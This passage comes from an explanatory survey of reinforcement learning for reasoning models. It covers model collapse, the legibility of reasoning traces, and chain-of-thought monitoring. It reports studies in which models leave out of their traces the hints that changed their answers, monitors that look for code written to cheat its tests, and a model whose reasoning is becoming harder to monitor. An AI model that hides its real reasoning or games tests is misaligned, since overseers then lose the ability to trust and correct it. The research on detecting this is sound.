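With enough attempts, lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64 percent chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read reasoning traces for the hardest problems that the base model solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The programming results show the same pattern, and a program that passes a set of tests is much harder to guess than a number. Guessing is therefore unlikely to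 explain the pattern, although six AIME problems are a small sample.

Fine-tuning on human-written solutions can also narrow a model's output. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 this way, pass@100 peaked within a few passes over the data and then fell. The simple fixes Yue and colleagues tried for reinforcement learning did not solve the problem. Sampling 32 traces per problem instead of 8 helped slightly, making the trained model's output more random did not close the gap, and adding a penalty for drift made pass@128 much worse.

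### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If Yue and colleagues are right, a reasoning model gets its abilities from pretraining, and reinforcement learning only makes them dependable. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* fits this view, since it describes models that gained little from reinforcement learning until they had learned to check their work and backtrack. Other researchers report larger changes from reinforcement learning. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer than usual, improved substantially on synthetic reasoning tasks that the base model did badly on.

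Such results are hard to interpret because outsiders rarely know what was in the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by training small models from scratch. Each model had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

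Zhang and colleagues found, as Yue and colleagues had, that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent on longer problems. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or far too hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the opposing studies had used problems of different difficulty.

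Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could do. When the researchers moved the same kind of arithmetic into a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, reinforcement learning failed if at most 0.1 percent of the pretraining data came from that setting. One percent was enough, even if it contained only the simplest two-operation problems. The model could then combine the basic steps into much longer solutions, some structured differently from its earlier examples.

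Whether this counts as new ability is partly a matter of definition. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99 percent, the model completes the proof in 37 percent of attempts. The model could already do each step, but in practice it can now solve a problem it could not solve before.

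The experiment used tiny models and artificial arithmetic, so the thresholds may not apply to large models. But its advice to train on problems that a model fails at first but solves in some of many attempts agrees with 2026 work on larger models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard training gets no signal from problems just beyond a model's limit, and proposes a curriculum to get past that limit. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, also say that models trained with reinforcement learning struggle to go beyond their base models. They add 128 expert demonstrations to the training and gradually reduce their influence, to guide the model without having it memorise them.

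Yan and colleagues note that models trained with reinforcement learning have begun to tackle open research problems. AI systems have solved some of the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, and computers have checked formal versions of the proofs.

A model cannot copy a proof from its pretraining data if nobody has written one, and proof checkers rule out a lucky guess. New proofs that pass a checker therefore refute the idea that trained models only repeat solutions from their training data. They do not settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because Yue and colleagues' claim concerns what a base model could produce in many attempts, not what its training data contained. Testing that claim would require giving the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts. Even if the base model clearly failed, the reason might only be that it was too unreliable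 over a long proof, as in the example with 100 steps.

### Model collapse

Variety can also disappear when each new model learns from the previous model's output. Suppose a model solves the apple problem by subtracting first in 99 percent of its traces and by adding first (23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9) in the other 1 percent. A developer samples 100 traces and trains the next model to reproduce them in the same proportions. There is a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 adds first. If none does, no later generation can recover that method from the data.

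The shares of common methods fluctuate too. On average, the chance that two random traces use different methods is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, where n is the number of traces sampled. With 100 traces per generation, that chance falls to about 37 percent of its original value after 100 generations, even if every model copies its data perfectly. Real models also make errors, which the next generation copies.

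Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text the previous one had produced. Rare content disappeared first, and later generations produced more and more improbable text. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

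Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) reply in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers normally add new data to old data instead of replacing it. In a simple linear model, they prove that if each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, the error is multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. They saw the same contrast in experiments with language models and image models. In the apple example, the method of adding first cannot disappear if the original traces stay in the training set, though it may become a smaller part of it.

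This makes collapse unlikely in pretraining as developers now do it. The K2 Team, for instance, mixed its model-written text with a slightly larger amount of other text. Keeping the original data will protect future models less if that data already contains model output, as the web pages DeepSeek collected did.

Training on checked traces differs from the experiments on collapse because the checker adds information that the model does not have. If a model begins to give the wrong answer 27 more often, a filter removes those traces before the next round, so wrong answers do not build up. Majority voting has no such filter, so it can reinforce the model's mistakes.

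But the checker tests only the final answer, so it accepts a trace that ends in 9 whether the model subtracted first, added first or made two errors that cancelled. Rare methods can still disappear and flawed reasoning can spread. Some training methods already in use limit the loss of variety. Yuan and colleagues kept one trace for each distinct list of equations, so a common method could not dominate the training data. Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round, as DeepSeek did when it built R1, so each new model began with everything the base model had learned in pretraining.

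## Whether people can read the traces and rely on them

People who write out a solution to the apple problem expect someone to read it, so they put the steps in a sensible order and use words the reader knows. Outcome reinforcement rewards a trace only for ending in 9, so an unreadable trace can also pass the checker, just as a lucky one can. Any clarity in the trace comes from the text the model learned from earlier, and the reward does nothing to preserve it.

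How far people can rely on such a trace depends on whether they can follow it (legibility) and whether it reflects what produced the answer (faithfulness). A trace that switches to Chinese halfway through may be faithful but illegible to an English reader, while a tidy English derivation may be easy to follow even though the model had settled on its answer before writing it. Legibility and faithfulness also differ in human solutions written up afterwards, like the NVIDIA volunteers', which explain why an answer is right better than they record how the writer reached it.

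### A reward for keeping to one language

*DeepSeek-R1* attributes R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to the base model, which was trained mainly on text in those two languages. The reward did not penalize this mixing, so if a trace switched languages halfway and still reached the correct answer, training made the whole trace more likely, including the switch.

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to

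words in the target language / all words in the trace.

A 20-word trace that should be in English but has five words in Chinese earns a language reward of 0.75. DeepSeek added this reward directly to the others, so it can change the total a lot. Other things being equal, a right answer after a trace entirely in the wrong language scores 1, the same as a wrong answer after a trace entirely in the right language.

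GRPO's rescaling can strengthen this effect. Suppose all 16 traces in a group are correct, but 15 are wholly in English and one has a tenth of its words in Chinese. The mixed trace's reward is only 0.1 lower, but dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −3.87, the same as a single wrong answer would get among 15 right ones. On problems the model already solves every time, this reward therefore mainly trains it to keep to one language.

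DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, which also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. The reward kept the language of the traces consistent, whereas without it they became steadily less consistent as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek kept the reward despite the lower coding scores because people prefer traces they can read.

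That is a small loss, but DeepSeek measured it on one small model, and a larger model that reasons in ways people would not might lose more. The reward is also a crude measure of readability because it only counts words, so a paragraph of English nonsense would earn the full score of 1.

### Measuring how readable traces are

Language mixing is easy to spot. To measure readability more broadly, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro give each trace two scores from 0 to 4. The legibility score measures whether the user who wrote the prompt could follow the text, and the coverage score measures whether the trace contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer. The researchers used questions too hard for a model to answer without a trace. They scored only traces with right answers,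 because a model that can't solve a question may write confused text for that reason alone.

The five models scored from 97.3 to 99.9 percent of the maximum for legibility and from 95.3 to 99.4 percent for coverage. R1 scored 99.2 percent for legibility and 98.1 percent for coverage, although it occasionally switched to Chinese. No trace scored below 2 for legibility, but coverage sometimes lapsed. Some of R1's traces lacked most of the necessary calculations, and some answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, had no support in the reasoning.

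Emmons and colleagues had first checked the grader by damaging good traces. They encoded the text, translated it into a fictional language or deleted important steps, and the scores fell as they should. One kind of damage imitated a strange writing style that other researchers had already found in real traces, even if these benchmarks produced few such traces. They acknowledge that traces outside benchmarks may deserve lower scores. A strong language model may also be able to follow a passage that most people could not.

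Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) used a more demanding test in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They cut off each trace at many points and gave the opening part to a much weaker model, which had to finish the problem. A trace's score, called its transfer utility, is the weaker model's accuracy averaged over all the cuts. If 23 − 20 = 3 appears early in a trace for the apple problem, the weaker model has only an addition left to do. The weaker model gets no help until the end if the trace digresses until the answer, 9.

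Across 84,396 traces from 12 open models, the more accurate models tended to score slightly lower, with a correlation of −0.39. Differences in length did not explain this. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81 percent, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. It was also the least repetitive, and a model that skips steps it does not need may leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

The claim in the paper's abstract that the best-performing models rank lowest is stronger than its results support. Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 ranked third and fourth for accuracy, but first and third for transfer utility. Both write long, repetitive traces. A capable model can evidently write traces that weaker models can use, though at greater length.

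The readers in this test were small models, not people. But developers often use a weaker model to check a stronger one, and transfer utility gave some indication of whether a weak model could verify a trace in mathematics or logic. It was less informative for factual questions.

The reasoning of newer models may be harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The near-perfect scores from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026.

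### Text that does no work

A passage can be readable and still contribute nothing to the answer. Some researchers call this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function. Reinforcement learning makes text more likely when it appears in successful traces, whether or not it contributed to the success.

This can happen through simple association. If a model tends to write "let me look at this carefully" just before it takes a good approach, training reinforces the phrase along with the approach.

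A trace can also keep steps that the model no longer needs. Early in training, a small model may need to write "23 − 20 = 3" before it can reach the answer, 9. After enough practice, it may be able to find 9 in a single pass. Traces with and without the step then earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the model to drop the step. It stays, correct and easy to follow, though the answer no longer depends on it.

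A length penalty, like those DeepSeek used for V4, would train the model to leave useless text out of its traces, because unnecessary words would lower the reward. But shorter traces also give an observer less evidence, so removing this text is not obviously an improvement.

At least on hard problems, erasing the whole trace makes accuracy collapse, so the model depends on it. But this does not show which sentences the model needed.

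Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, studied how models use what is already in a trace. They interrupted three open models working on AIME problems and inserted the correct solution, worded as if the model had just thought of it. The models often kept going for thousands of tokens instead of adopting it and stopping, and sometimes rejected it and gave a wrong answer. One model accepted the right answer, 315, only nearly 3,000 tokens after the researchers had inserted it, and wrote that it was running out of time.

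The study shows that a correct argument in a trace may have no effect on the answer, so not everything in a trace can be treated as a cause of the answer. The researchers go too far in concluding that the traces do not reflect genuine reasoning. It can make sense for a model to doubt a solution that suddenly appears in the middle of its work, and the inserted text may have looked unlike the model's own. The study was also small and used models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, two of them trained by distillation.

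### A voice that DeepSeek designed

DeepSeek designed R1's traces to read like a person thinking aloud, and they are easy to mistake for that. It had annotators restyle some of R1-Zero's traces, and it set rules for the traces it generated for general requests. Those traces had to use short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting, and they had to open by considering who the user is and what they need, including unstated needs.

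DeepSeek applied the style even to very simple sums that needed no thought. To get suitable responses to them, it showed its V3 model an example in which the question was 5 + 4 and the trace began "I need to add the numbers 5 and 4." A later model that writes "I need to" before an easy sum has learned to write that way, so the phrase isn't evidence of effort.

DeepSeek has acknowledged that this style may encourage unwarranted trust, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that what it calls artificial traces helped the model identify what users wanted and what format they had asked for. A trace can therefore improve an answer even when a designer chose its style.

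DeepSeek also wanted the solution shown after the trace to match it, so it instructed V3 to stay consistent with the trace and add no new reasoning when writing solutions for the fine-tuning data. This makes the solution a fair summary of the trace, but users cannot tell by comparing the two whether the trace is a fair account of the computation inside the network.

### Whether models mention what influenced them

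Researchers cannot yet interpret a network's computation well enough to compare it with a trace line by line. But they can change something in the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and look in the trace for any mention of what they changed.

Anthropic did this in 2025 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once with a hint pointing to one of the options. There were six kinds of hint. In one, the user mentioned that a professor favoured a certain answer, and in another, the answer was sitting in the question's metadata. If a model chose a different option without the hint and switched to the hinted one when the hint was there, the hint had probably influenced it. The measure of faithfulness was

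switches where the trace mentions using the hint / all switches to the hinted option,

with a correction for switches that would have happened by chance.

For example, a model might answer 9 to a question about apples but 27 when the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is 27. A faithful trace would mention the professor's opinion, while an unfaithful one would omit this and contain some arithmetic that leads to 27.

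Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and R1 in 39 percent. Both mentioned it more often than comparable models without reasoning training, but they still left it out most of the time. The traces that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also found that outcome reinforcement raised faithfulness considerably at first, but faithfulness then levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder set. One would expect this from a reward that depends only on the answer. Such a reward encourages the model to write down a consideration when doing so helps it get the answer right, and otherwise neither encourages nor discourages it.

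In this test, a model can copy the hinted option without working anything out, so its trace need not mention the hint. The results therefore show that a trace can omit a simple influence, but not that a model could carry out a long calculation or plan without writing any of it down.

### Reading traces for oversight

That distinction is the basis for using traces as a safety measure. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues, a group from several AI developers and research institutes, argued that models which reason in ordinary language offer an unusual opportunity, because a person or another model can read the reasoning and look for an intention to misbehave. When a task is too hard for a single pass, the model has to write down its working, and any such intention should appear there. The group also warned that developers could lose this opportunity by changing how they train models or by adopting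 designs that reason without text.

A trace is monitorable if an observer can work out from it what the model did, even if it omits much else and so is not completely faithful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading traces can be far more effective than watching only actions and final outputs. The tests behind that claim come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. In some tests, the monitor must detect whether a planted hint affected the answer, as in Anthropic's experiment. In others, it must identify which method the model used, or whether the result has a certain property, such as code written to cheat its tests.

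The score for each test combines two rates:

score = share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared.

A monitor that detects 80 percent of real cases and clears 90 percent of innocent ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a clear decline on these tests. A monitor that read only the traces did worse with GPT-6 Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter traces, some empty or nearly so, and much of the gap closed when the two models' traces were equally long.

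In two of the tests, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change, much as they had when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 were given hints. In one of those two tests, on health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted information more often than Sol's did, and they were more candid about it than Astra's own traces.

Astra can also do much more than earlier models when it has to answer without a trace. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the basic argument for monitoring traces, because a model that can do more without a trace has less need to write out its reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models had little control over the contents of their traces. Astra has considerably more control,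 which makes its traces less reliable as evidence.

Part of Astra's design may also make its reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used a method called recurrent depth, or looped transformers, in part of the model. Such a network sends its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it writes a token. This lets it do more sequential steps per token, so some of the reasoning that would otherwise be written out never appears as text. Safety experts told Fortune they feared that people would lose the ability to monitor what AI agents are thinking sooner as a result. The published tests do not separate the effect of the design from that of the training.

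OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it respected safety restrictions better than Sol and that monitors would also watch its actions. The company says it will not let its models become harder to monitor beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that they behave well, but it has not published the limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports that the model may also be harder to monitor, but describes the evidence as weak.

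Rewarding traces for looking acceptable can make them less informative, so some developers limit how they train on them. OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on its models' traces, and has promised to report monitorability results for future frontier models for as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring. Anthropic (2025) wrote in a December 2025 update to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought. In contrast, DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 covered the reasoning as well as the answer. R1's language reward also acts on the trace, but it seems a smaller risk because it targets the choice of language rather than the content.

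Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Several developers show users only a summary of the trace, so Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study. Most of what the public knows about the strongest models' traces therefore comes from the companies that sell the models and from a few evaluators those companies give access to.

### When faithfulness matters

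A trace can be useful even if it is not faithful. The argument "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9" is sound no matter who wrote it or why, and anyone who can add and subtract can confirm it. Mathematicians likewise judge a published proof without asking how its author found it. Readers still have to check the steps, because wrong steps can lead to a right answer, but they need only the text to do so.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, defend a broader version of this view. They argue that models reason by imitating thinking aloud, trying out different routes and building on the results. This differs from human reasoning, and they expect it to fail in surprising places because models lack common sense and contact with the world. But it solves problems, so they count it as a form of reasoning and not as parroting. They do not claim that traces are faithful. If they are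 right, text can be part of how a model solves a problem without fully describing how the model solved it.

The argument works where the reader can test the conclusion. It does not help a patient who reads a plausible explanation of why a certain drug suits them, when the model recommended it because the patient had mentioned it first. Each statement in the explanation might be true, but the patient needs to know that the model would have recommended something else if they had not mentioned the drug, and only a faithful trace would reveal that. A developer also needs a faithful trace to learn whether a model did poorly on a test because the test was hard or because the model was not using its full ability.

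People are therefore much safer treating a trace as an argument to check than as an account of how the model works. Unfortunately, the conversational style that DeepSeek gave R1 encourages people to read its traces as such accounts.

### When traces become pretraining data

Reinforced traces continue to circulate after their original use. Developers publish them in open datasets, users post them online, and some developers, such as the K2 Team, deliberately generate them for pretraining. Anthropic's reports on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 state that the training data included text generated by other models, but not whether that text included traces.

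A later base model trained on these traces would learn their habits along with their content. "Wait, let me check" would be common in its data, even where the check hadn't helped the original model. When such a model begins to write "wait" during reinforcement learning, its developers will find it harder to tell whether the habit is useful or just copied from its training data. The model could also learn to give a respectable reason for an answer it reached some other way, because many of the traces did so.

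A model trained on millions of worked steps might also learn to do some of them in a single forward pass, and then write fewer of them out. That would fit with Astra being able to do more without a trace, but many other changes would produce the same result, and OpenAI has not named this as a cause.

The effect could also be good. R1's small cold start was enough to give it a readable style, so a large supply of clear traces in pretraining might make later models easier to follow. Developers could select for legibility with a grader like the one Emmons and colleagues built. They could not select for faithfulness this way, because a trace that leaves out the real reason for an answer can look exactly like one that includes it. Detecting the difference would require running the original model again with a changed prompt, and people who collect traces from the web usually have only the text.
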